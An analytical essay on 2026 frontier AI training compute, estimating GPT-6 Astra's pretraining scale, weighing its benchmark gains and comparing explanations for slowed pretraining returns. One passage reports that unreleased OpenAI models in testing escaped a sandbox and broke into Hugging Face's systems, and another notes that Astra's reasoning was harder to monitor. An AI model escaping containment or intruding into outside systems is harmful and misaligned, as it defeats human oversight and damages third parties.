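The next table shows how much pretraining compute the cluster could have supplied. The last column compares chip time with Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5, counting each GB200 as 2.5 of the older H100s.

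| Pretraining on 100,000 GB200s | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4.5's run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 to 2.1 times |
| 60 days | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 to 4.2 times |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 to 6.3 times |
| 120 days | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.8 to 8.3 times |

Astra's pretraining would have overtaken GPT-4.5's after between two and ten weeks. It probably did, since a lab that assembles 100,000 chips for pretraining is unlikely to stop after two weeks. But if GPT-4.5's run was near the top of Epoch AI's range, the increase may have been small, and RL could account for most of what made Astra's run the largest "by far".

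Even the full 10²⁷ FLOP would be a modest increase by OpenAI's old standards. It is about 50 times GPT-4's compute, three and a half years later, or roughly threefold growth a year. With 8-bit arithmetic, the rate is closer to fourfold, still slightly below the 4 to 5 times a year that Epoch AI had estimated for frontier models. If OpenAI had kept to its old pattern, GPT-5 would have been a run of this size.

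### Two forecasts

Epoch AI forecast in September 2025 that OpenAI would probably train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI is telling the truth about its largest run, Epoch AI was right. But more RL alone could have raised the total above GPT-4.5's, so Clark's remark is better evidence about pretraining.

The run also took up a much smaller share of OpenAI's compute than it would have in early 2025. That year, Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, or 40% of the roughly 500,000 that he estimated OpenAI had at the start of the year. He thought it "would be pretty irresponsible" to tie up around half of the company's chips for three months. Astra's cluster was equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, which is about 14% of the 1.74 million H100 equivalents that OpenAI was using by the end of 2025.

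OpenAI faced constraints besides money and chips. Brockman agreed with the Stratechery interviewer's suggestion that a difficult start with Nvidia's hardware had made it harder to release very large models on time, and that the hardware was now working. He also said OpenAI was short of compute and had cancelled Sora, its video generator, because it could not give Sora priority over other work.

In the spring of 2026, Nesov expected OpenAI to train a model on the scale of Anthropic's Mythos within the year and to charge perhaps $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. He based this timing on how much memory each scale-up domain has. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, he argued that Nvidia's systems were a year behind for models with trillions of parameters and would stay behind until 2028 or 2029 for models with tens of trillions. He expected OpenAI to catch up in 2026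 and then fall behind again unless it obtained Google's TPUs or another alternative.

Astra costs exactly $10 and $50, which is weaker confirmation than it looks. *GPT-6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) points out that Anthropic charges the same for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, so OpenAI may simply have matched its competitor's price. The price is also weak evidence that Astra is larger than GPT-5.5, which costs $5 and $30.

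The little evidence on size favours Nesov. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Astra is "a very large model" and that a limited release would give the company time to add serving capacity. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters in total. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size would fit into the 14 terabytes of memory in a GB200 rack, so OpenAI could have served one in 2026.

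The compute estimates lead to a similar conclusion. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong post, puts Mythos 5, a later version of Anthropic's model, at probably 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Astra's estimated total is close to that, given how rough both numbers are. But the post adds that GPT-5.5 may have used as much as Mythos 5, which is hard to reconcile with Clark's statement, because 100,000 chips could then hardly have made Astra's run larger "by far" in the time available. Either OpenAI used many more than 100,000 chips or, more likely, GPT-5.5's run was smaller than Mythos 5's. Nesov was right about the price and apparently about the timing, but whether Astra is as large as Mythos remains unknown.

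### Whether the gains grew with the run

Astra improved enormously on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model, in some tests and hardly at all in others. The scores in the table come from OpenAI, except Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. That score comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, via Willison.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude model listed |
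|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (Standard harness) | 7.8% | 62.7% | 30.2% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| AutomationBench (office work) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 90.2% |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 73.7% |
| LifeSciBench (biology) | 59.9% | 60.3% | none listed |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 | 65.7 |

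The last row is evidence that the largest run in OpenAI's history did not produce a model that was better at everything. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines many tests into one index. At launch, Astra was level with Sol on that index and about five points below Claude Fable 5.1. On the company's separate index for coding agents, Astra scored 2 points higher than Sol at about the same cost, according to Willison.

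Four days after the launch, however, Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3 of its index, on which Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first place with 53 points. The models had not changed, so much of the earlier gap between them had come from the index's choice of tests and weights.

The two most impressive results have weaknesses too. Epoch AI's corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 problems, so Astra's 15-point lead over Sol amounts to about six problems. Sol had already solved most of the set, which left little room to measure how much better a stronger model is.

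Earlier scores on ARC-AGI-3 left plenty of room to improve, and the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is the strongest single sign of a large improvement. But on the day of release, ARC Prize also tested Astra with a different harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. The second harness kept the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work. Without any further training, Astra's score rose 37 points to 99.9%, and the cost of the test fell from $26,000 to $19,000. OpenAI's headline claim for ARC-AGI-3 uses the higher score, which is not comparable with older models' results on the Standard harness.

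If Ord is right about breadth, small gains on nearly every task would suggest pretraining, and large gains on practised tasks would suggest RL. By that standard, Astra's gains look mostly like the result of RL. Astra improved most at operating computers and carrying out long technical tasks, and OpenAI says it trained Astra specifically for professional work. Gains in biology and health were mostly small. On Humanity's Last Exam, which depends heavily on broad knowledge, Astra scored 57.2% with tools, behind all three Claude models in the table.

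One odd result, however, suggests a larger base model. On a test of reading the sheet music of string quartets, Astra scored 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.19 for Sol. OpenAI is very unlikely to have given sheet music a high priority in RL. But better image processing could explain this result without a larger base model, and companies also choose which surprising results to publish.

The most suggestive evidence comes from how Astra reasons. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, and attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. That fits Epoch AI's suggestion, in its reply to Ord, that models may have to be larger to do more reasoning per token. Brockman also told Stratechery that instructions OpenAI had painstakingly written telling its models how to do things now make Astra perform worse, because it finds better methods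 on its own. Neither observation separates the effect of the base model from that of RL, which can also teach a model to write less. OpenAI also says that Astra has more control over what it writes on simpler tasks.

Over a longer period, progress looks steady. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, GPT-5 scores 150 and Astra 167, a gain of 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 a year. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. So the return to very large runs brought no obvious acceleration. The larger run may have prevented a slowdown, if the gains from RL were shrinking at the same time, or it may have added little, and the index can't show which.

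### Reinforcement learning at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI continued to pursue RL as it turned to pretraining. In August it was preparing what it called its largest planned frontier RL run, but it had to postpone the run for reasons unrelated to returns to compute. In July, OpenAI models in testing had escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports that OpenAI shut down parts of Astra's training in August, though other unreleased models had carried out the attack.

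OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused the RL that prepares its latest models for deployment for two weeks, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. Astra came out six days after that run restarted, so the released model can have gained little or nothing from it. Any benefit will appear in a later model. OpenAI was waiting to expand RL, so any drop in the chips it used for RL in August would not have meant that it was losing interest.

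The size of that run is unknown, and so is the amount of RL Astra had already received. If "largest" refers to compute, OpenAI was planning to increase RL in absolute terms at about the time it completed its largest pretraining run. Both stages would then be growing, and pretraining's share of training compute could be rising or falling. Suppose Astra's pretraining used the 100,000-chip cluster for 60 days. If an RL run used the same chips for another 60 days, pretraining would account for half of the total chip time. If the RL run used 200,000 chips for 60 days, pretraining would account for a third.

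Other remarks suggest that work outside pretraining was taking substantial compute. Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", although he did not say whether he meant Astra's training run or the company's compute in general. Axios reported that Astra was the first OpenAI model trained with significant supervision from other models. If those models read and judged Astra's attempts, they also used compute, which an estimate based only on Astra's own operations would leave out.

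### Later releases and the next runs

More models followed within weeks. In September, xAI released Grok 4.7, and the next day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, about an hour before OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Willison, *10 posts tagged "gpt-6-astra"*, 2026). Willison called this "a new price war". Google announced its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026).

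Such frequent releases are poor evidence of new pretraining. A lab can pretrain several models at once, but it can also produce a new version in a few weeks by giving an existing base model more RL or distilling a large model into a cheaper one. OpenAI may have distilled GPT-6 Sol and Luna from Astra. If so, customers who never pay for Astra still benefit from its pretraining, and a price war would give OpenAI a good reason to sell them the smaller models.

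Hardware plans are better evidence of what the labs want to be able to train. In May 2026, Elon Musk announced that SpaceX had almost finished new training software for a cluster of 220,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, and confirmed that the company would use it for Grok 5, according to IBTimes Australia's *SpaceX Develops Custom AI Training Stack in C for Massive Compute Cluster*. On the assumptions used for Astra, 120 days on that cluster would yield about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Musk also suggested that the software could be more than ten times as fast as JAX, Google's widely used framework. On the same chips at the same precision, that would be possible only if the baseline ran below 10% of the chips' peak speed. A well-run pretraining job that already reaches 40% could become at most 2.5 times as fast.

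Huang said that 400,000 GPUs would come next for OpenAI. That is almost exactly the number of chips planned for all eight buildings at Abilene. A 120-day run on the whole site would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times the estimate for Astra. Infobae notes that Huang gave no starting date. He also did not say how OpenAI would divide the chips between pretraining and RL.

*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects a pretraining run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, 15 times its figure for Mythos 5. That is almost fourfold growth a year over two years, close to the old trend. Sparser networks should make each operation about twice as effective. But the post calculates that the 2028 model would have only about two ninths of the training data it needs, and does not settle how much of the gain from sparsity would remain with that shortage.

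## What a return to pretraining would show about why its gains had slowed

Pretraining runs appear to have grown again in 2026. This growth does not prove the allocation explanation, that labs had merely used their additional compute elsewhere, because several other explanations of the slowdown also predict larger runs. Most of those explanations also predict that the larger runs will produce gains.

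### The allocation explanation as an argument

The explanation has four premises:

1. Labs had too little compute to expand everything at once.
2. An extra unit of compute brought more if they used it for RL or longer reasoning than if they used it for pretraining.
3. The return to pretraining had not itself fallen, so another tenfold increase would have improved a model about as much as earlier ones did.
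4. Labs put compute where they expect it to bring the most.

If all four are true, pretraining grew slowly because labs had a better option in RL, and it should grow faster again once RL loses that advantage. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, made the same argument in a post quoted by Transformer. He wrote that pretraining was not dead but was waiting for reasoning "to catch up to log-linear returns", meaning returns in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount. In his view, the first increases in RL brought unusually large gains, and pretraining will be competitive again once those gains shrink to an ordinary size.

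The first two premises are in some tension. In Epoch AI's illustration, it costs $4 million to triple post-training and $400 million to triple pretraining. A lab with $400 million to spend could triple its post-training and still have $396 million left for pretraining. At those prices, the RL run itself can't have prevented a larger pretraining run.

Experiments could have taken chips from pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, media reports indicate that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments. Mark Chen said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that exploratory research still took more compute than training the models. Every month or two, he and a colleague rank about 300 projects and allocate chips accordingly. The explanation that pretraining gains slowed because labs shifted resources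 to RL is much more plausible if those resources include the chips used for these experiments and for serving long answers, as well as the researchers' time. The RL runs themselves could compete with pretraining for a large part of a lab's chips only later, when RL took as much chip time as pretraining, as it did for Grok 4.

A larger pretraining run mainly tests the third premise. If OpenAI trains a base model with ten times the compute and gets the usual improvement, then scaling up pretraining still works as well as it did before. That result can't show whether OpenAI was short of compute in 2024 or whether RL was then the better use of it.

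Larger pretraining runs would only partly test even the third premise, because it is about returns in 2024 and 2025. Greg Brockman said that GPT-5.5's base model incorporated about two years of research. That research may have restored returns that had fallen. In that case, a larger run would be worthwhile in 2026 even though the same run would have disappointed in 2025.

### Four other explanations

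The best-known alternative explanation is that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, writes that after GPT-4, companies kept making their models larger and training them more intensively, but saw diminishing gains and so changed course. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, divides the history similarly. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026.

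In the strongest version of this view, Ord suggests that labs had already used most of the valuable text, so more text improved prediction without making models much more useful. Chen told Latent Space that scaling laws had held for almost ten orders of magnitude, which is consistent with Ord's suggestion because the standard scaling laws describe prediction error. If Ord is right, pretraining should stay flat until labs find new data or methods, and a larger run without them should improve models less than earlier ones did.

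Newport's order of events does not fit what Chen says about OpenAI. Chen told Core Memory that the company had bet on reasoning more than two years earlier, when pretraining was "working great" and the bet was very unpopular. He told Latent Space that people inside OpenAI asked why they should do something else when they had a machine that worked. So OpenAI's research on reasoning probably did not begin as a response to disappointing pretraining. OpenAI may still have moved large amounts of compute to reasoning a year or two later because pretraining had become disappointing.

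A second possibility is that the labs were waiting for hardware. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a post quoted by Transformer that it takes time to build projects such as Stargate and Colossus 2, which would allow runs a hundred times larger than GPT-4's. Josh You told Transformer that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic. Releasing one every three years would require about fivefold annual growth. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company already had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one had enough compute.

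If a shortage of hardware held pretraining back, pretraining runs should grow soon after large enough clusters start operating, whatever is happening to RL. A shortage can explain why OpenAI did not go beyond GPT-4.5, but it doesn't explain well why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI had already managed the larger run and its total compute roughly quadrupled in 2025.

Large models may also have been too expensive to serve. GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the GPT-4o prices that Lockwood lists. Meanwhile, labs had learned to make smaller models more capable. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, estimates that GPT-4o and Claude 3.6 Sonnet were 4 to 8 times smaller than GPT-4 and performed as well or better.

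If serving costs were the obstacle, larger models should return when better hardware makes them cheaper to run, or when a small model has to reason for so long that a large one would cost less per answer. tmychow expects the second. In the same essay, tmychow argues that labs with many kinds of customers would need RL in a great many subjects, which is expensive, and that RL in one subject can damage skills in others. For example, models trained for chat play worse chess than models with little training beyond pretraining.

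GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, about an eighth and a third of GPT-4.5's prices, although OpenAI probably trained it with more compute. This suggests that large models have become cheaper to serve, but competition also affects prices. Serving costs are also a better explanation for the size of the models labs sell than for the size of the largest models they train, because a lab can distil a large model into a small one.

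Finally, pretraining may have slowed because runs at particular labs went wrong. The main evidence is the reports of OpenAI's difficulties during GPT-5's development. A few days after Google released Gemini 3, Chen said in the Core Memory interview that OpenAI had been "supercharging" its pretraining for the last half year. He claimed that it had built up a new team and could now compete with Gemini 3 on pretraining. If failed runs were the cause, each lab should resume growth once it has fixed its own methods, and competitors without such problems had no need to pause. But in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models from all labs used less than three times its compute, and it would be a strange coincidence if so many labs had failed at once.

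The table compares what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause.

| Explanation | Pretraining grows again when | Gain from the next tenfold increase | RL's share of training compute at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | RL no longer brings more per unit of compute | About as large as before | Already large |
| Fallen returns or too little data | Labs find new data or methods, if ever | Smaller, unless they do | Large and still rising |
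| Hardware | Large enough clusters start operating | About as large as before | Could be anything |
| Serving costs | Large models become cheaper to run, or long reasoning becomes dearer than a larger model | About as large as before, but partly hidden if the lab sells only distilled models | Could be anything |
| Failed runs | Each lab repairs its own methods | About as large as before | Could be anything |

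Several of these causes probably operated together. Transformer combines allocation with hardware, and tmychow combines it with serving costs.

### GPT-4.5 and the Llama trend

The explanations differ most clearly on whether a given increase in pretraining had begun to improve models less than before. GPT-4.5 is a better test of this than any 2026 model because OpenAI trained it while the supposed decline was happening.

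In the same essay, tmychow compares GPT-4.5 with a trend across Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Because the period was so short, tmychow assumes that training methods hardly improved between them, so differences in benchmark scores come mostly from differences in pretraining compute. tmychow then fits a relationship between compute and scores and uses it to predict GPT-4.5's score from its compute.

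Comparing GPT-4.5 with the Llama trend requires an estimate of its training compute. The essay assumes GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4, and estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP from three rough calculations. Reports that GPT-4 had 280 billion active parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens give 2.2 × 10²⁵ (6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion). Reports that it was trained on 25,000 A100 chips for 90 days at a third of their peak speed give 2 × 10²⁵. Multiplying GPT-3's compute by a hundred, the usual increase between generations, gives 3 × 10²⁵. If GPT-4.5 used 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, its scores are on or above the Llama trend.

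This is evidence against a collapse in returns, but it isn't strong. The largest Llama model took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the test assumes the trend holds up to about six times that compute. Epoch AI's estimates also put GPT-4.5's compute anywhere from about 4 to 16 times the essay's figure for GPT-4. GPT-4.5 did better than the test implies if the low estimate is right, and worse if the high one is. In addition, Meta made the smallest Llama models by pruning a larger model and training them on the outputs of others. If the fit counts only their own training compute, they look too good for their size, which would flatten the trend and make it easier for GPT-4.5 to beat.

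A more serious problem is that one OpenAI model isn't enough to measure how much OpenAI gains from more pretraining. Suppose that on the Llama trend a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, from 60 at GPT-4's compute to 70 at GPT-4.5's. Suppose also that OpenAI's data and post-training in 2025 added 8 points more than Meta's at any scale. A model with GPT-4's compute and OpenAI's 2025 data and post-training would then score 68. If ten times the pretraining compute now added only 4 points, GPT-4.5 would score 72, which is above the trend even though the return to pretraining had fallen by more than half.

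A reader of the essay raised a similar objection, that post-training has become more effective and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks people look at, so outsiders can't tell what pretraining contributed without access to the base models. The essay's second method is meant to allow for such progress. It starts from GPT-4's actual score and assumes that training became four times as efficient each year, or 16 times over two years. With ten times the compute, the total is 160. The result is very similar, but on a logarithmic scale the extra compute supplies less than half of the 160-fold increase, and the rest depends on an assumed rate of progress in methods.

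Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives the contrary reading. It finds it notable that pretraining seemed to bring weaker returns than it used to. It also argues that GPT-5 probably did not have a substantially better base model, which is some evidence that OpenAI thought the returns from more pretraining were weak relative to those from RL. But the allocation explanation also assumes that pretraining's returns are weak relative to RL's. OpenAI would have made the same choice if pretraining's returns had not fallen and RL's were higher, so GPT-5 supports the second premise without counting against the third.

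A commenter objected that OpenAI may have just wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model it could serve. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* similarly describes GPT-5 as a product release, made up of a family of models and a router that chooses between them. It predicts that the next big increase in pretraining will come later. Since GPT-5 did not come from a larger pretraining run, people's disappointment with it is weak evidence about what a larger run would bring.

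OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4.5 is harder to dismiss. A month and a half after releasing the model, the company announced that it would withdraw it from developers, and it never sold a version with reasoning training. If the larger base model was as good as the trend implies, and better base models gain more from RL, OpenAI had good reason to build on it. Epoch AI's explanation is that the experiments and the RL would have cost too much on a model of that size. That is plausible, but it means that OpenAI could not in practice get part of the return to pretraining. The dispute over GPT-4.5 is therefore partly about how to define that return. Someone who defines it as what a lab can earn after paying for RL and serving could reasonably say that it had fallen, even if the base model improved as much as expected.

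### How much a successful run would show

Suppose a lab completes a much larger pretraining run and the model improves as much as the old trend implies. Before the run, an observer might have given each of the five explanations a 20% probability, treating them as mutually exclusive for simplicity. If this result had a 20% chance of happening if returns had fallen and an 80% chance under each of the other four explanations, the observer should lower the probability of fallen returns from 20% to about 6%. The probability of the allocation explanation rises only from 20% to about 24%, as does that of each of the other three.

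The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A successful run is good evidence against the explanation that returns to pretraining were exhausted. It doesn't change the relative likelihood of the other explanations (allocation, hardware, serving costs and failed runs), provided that each would make success equally likely.

An unsuccessful run would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that pretraining yields less than it used to, or that this particular run had a fault. Labs also have good reasons not to announce failed runs, so the runs outsiders hear about will make pretraining look better than it is.

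Astra is not yet a clear case of success either. Its largest gains came in the kinds of work that labs train models to do through RL, and outsiders can't tell how well its base model would have performed with its predecessor's RL training.

### The order of events

The explanations that predict a successful run imply different timing for it. If allocation was the main cause, pretraining should resume at each lab after RL has become a large part of its training compute. If hardware was the main cause, it should resume when the chips arrive. If failed runs were the main cause, it should resume when the lab has fixed its methods.

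By Epoch AI's arithmetic, RL's growth has to slow eventually however well RL works, so a slowdown alone would not support the allocation explanation. RL's share of training compute when pretraining started to grow would be more informative. If a lab expanded pretraining while RL was only 5% of its training compute, it could have tripled RL with just 10% more compute. The lab would have had little reason to delay pretraining in favor of RL, which would count strongly against the allocation explanation. If RL had reached half of training compute, the timing would fit the explanation.

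xAI is the clearest case, because it disclosed roughly how it used new chips. Its Colossus cluster reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025. If a lack of chips had been all that was holding back pretraining, Grok 4 should have had more of it than Grok 3. Instead xAI kept pretraining the same and, by its own account, increased RL tenfold. That fits the premise that RL paid more, though it would also fit a fall in the return to pretraining.

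OpenAI's renewed effort on pretraining began around May 2025, judging by Chen's "last half year". That was months before GPT-5 came out, while RL was still growing fast from a small base. The early start favours the explanation that OpenAI was fixing a problem. But a lab that expected RL's advantage to end within a year would also start early, because the research and preparation for a large run take so long. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know when OpenAI gave pretraining more compute, and Chen gave a date only for the effort.

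The new chips at Abilene came later, in the last months of 2025. If Kan and colleagues are right, OpenAI used them for GPT-5.5's RL before the Astra pretraining that 第一财经 reported. If hardware had been the only constraint, one might have expected OpenAI to start a large pretraining run as soon as it could. Using the cluster for RL first makes sense if RL still yielded larger gains than pretraining in early 2026. But OpenAI may simply have had a finished base model for GPT-5.5 already and not have been ready to start the next one.

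The date of a return to larger pretraining runs would make it especially difficult to tell whether limited hardware or serving costs had held labs back, because the same Nvidia racks made it possible to train larger models and to serve them. Google's TPUs could serve very large models earlier, so both explanations predict that Google would return to larger pretraining runs before OpenAI. Gemini 3's reputation for strong pretraining fits this prediction, but Google has not said whether it trained the model with more compute.

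One forecast was also too slow, if outside estimates are right. In 2025, You told Transformer that he did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. A LessWrong estimate puts Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June 2026, at about 1.3 × 10²⁷. Anthropic may have got suitable chips sooner than You expected, or RL may have lost its advantage sooner, and the date alone is compatible with both explanations.

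### When both stages grow

A lab can greatly increase its pretraining compute without turning away from RL. For example, a lab that splits 200 units of training compute evenly between pretraining and RL might grow to 1,000 units, then use 300 for pretraining and 700 for RL. Its pretraining compute would triple, but 600 of the 800 new units would go to RL, and pretraining's share would fall from 50% to 30%. It would be wrong to say that this lab returned to pretraining because RL was yielding less.

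If both stages grow to 500 units, either the allocation explanation or the hardware explanation could be right. A lab would divide its compute this way if RL had lost its advantage and added compute now helped equally in both stages, or if it had helped equally all along and the lab had only been waiting for chips. The two explanations differ on what should have happened earlier. Under the allocation explanation, pretraining should have stayed the same size while RL and the lab's total compute grew. Under the hardware explanation, neither stage should have grown much until the chips arrived.

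Only a rise in pretraining's share of compute would mean that labs had shifted back towards it. There is no public evidence of such a rise, and there are reasons not to expect one. OpenAI was preparing its largest RL run in August 2026. Chen told Latent Space that separate parts of OpenAI's research organisation work on pretraining, on RL, and on alignment and post-training, and that the company looks for ways to scale each. If labs follow the pattern in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, pretraining can set new records every year without regaining the share it had before 2024.

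### Disclosures that would settle it

The compute used in each training stage, for several successive models, would settle more than any other figure. It would have to be reported in both operations and chip time, since the two give different shares. It would also have to include the compute used to generate synthetic data. With these figures for GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Astra, readers could check how large RL had become when OpenAI's pretraining started to grow, and whether pretraining's share rose or fell afterwards. The start dates of the runs, including any that OpenAI abandoned, would show whether growth followed new chips or repairs.

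To measure how much additional pretraining improves models, outsiders would also need the scores of base models before RL. Even these scores can mislead, because labs now put worked solutions into pretraining data. If an earlier model learned to write those solutions through RL, the new base model gets some of the benefits of RL from its data, and its score makes pretraining look more productive than it was. Comparing two base models that a lab trained on the same mixture of data, one with ten times the compute of the other, would avoid this problem. Their prediction errors on the same human-written text would show whether the scaling law still holds, and their scores after identical RL would show whether the improvement is useful.

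Until labs publish such figures, the best substitute may be to look at skills that are hard to train with RL. Chen told Latent Space that RL is hardest to apply where experts disagree about what is good, as in creative writing. Large improvements in creative writing would therefore be more likely to come from pretraining than would improvements in mathematics or programming. The same disagreement makes creative writing hard to score, so the measurements would be noisy.

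The most useful documents for learning why OpenAI held back in 2024 and 2025 would be its own forecasts from the time, since none of these figures would show the reason directly. The most relevant forecasts would be of what GPT-4.5 would gain from its extra compute and what the same chips would achieve in RL.
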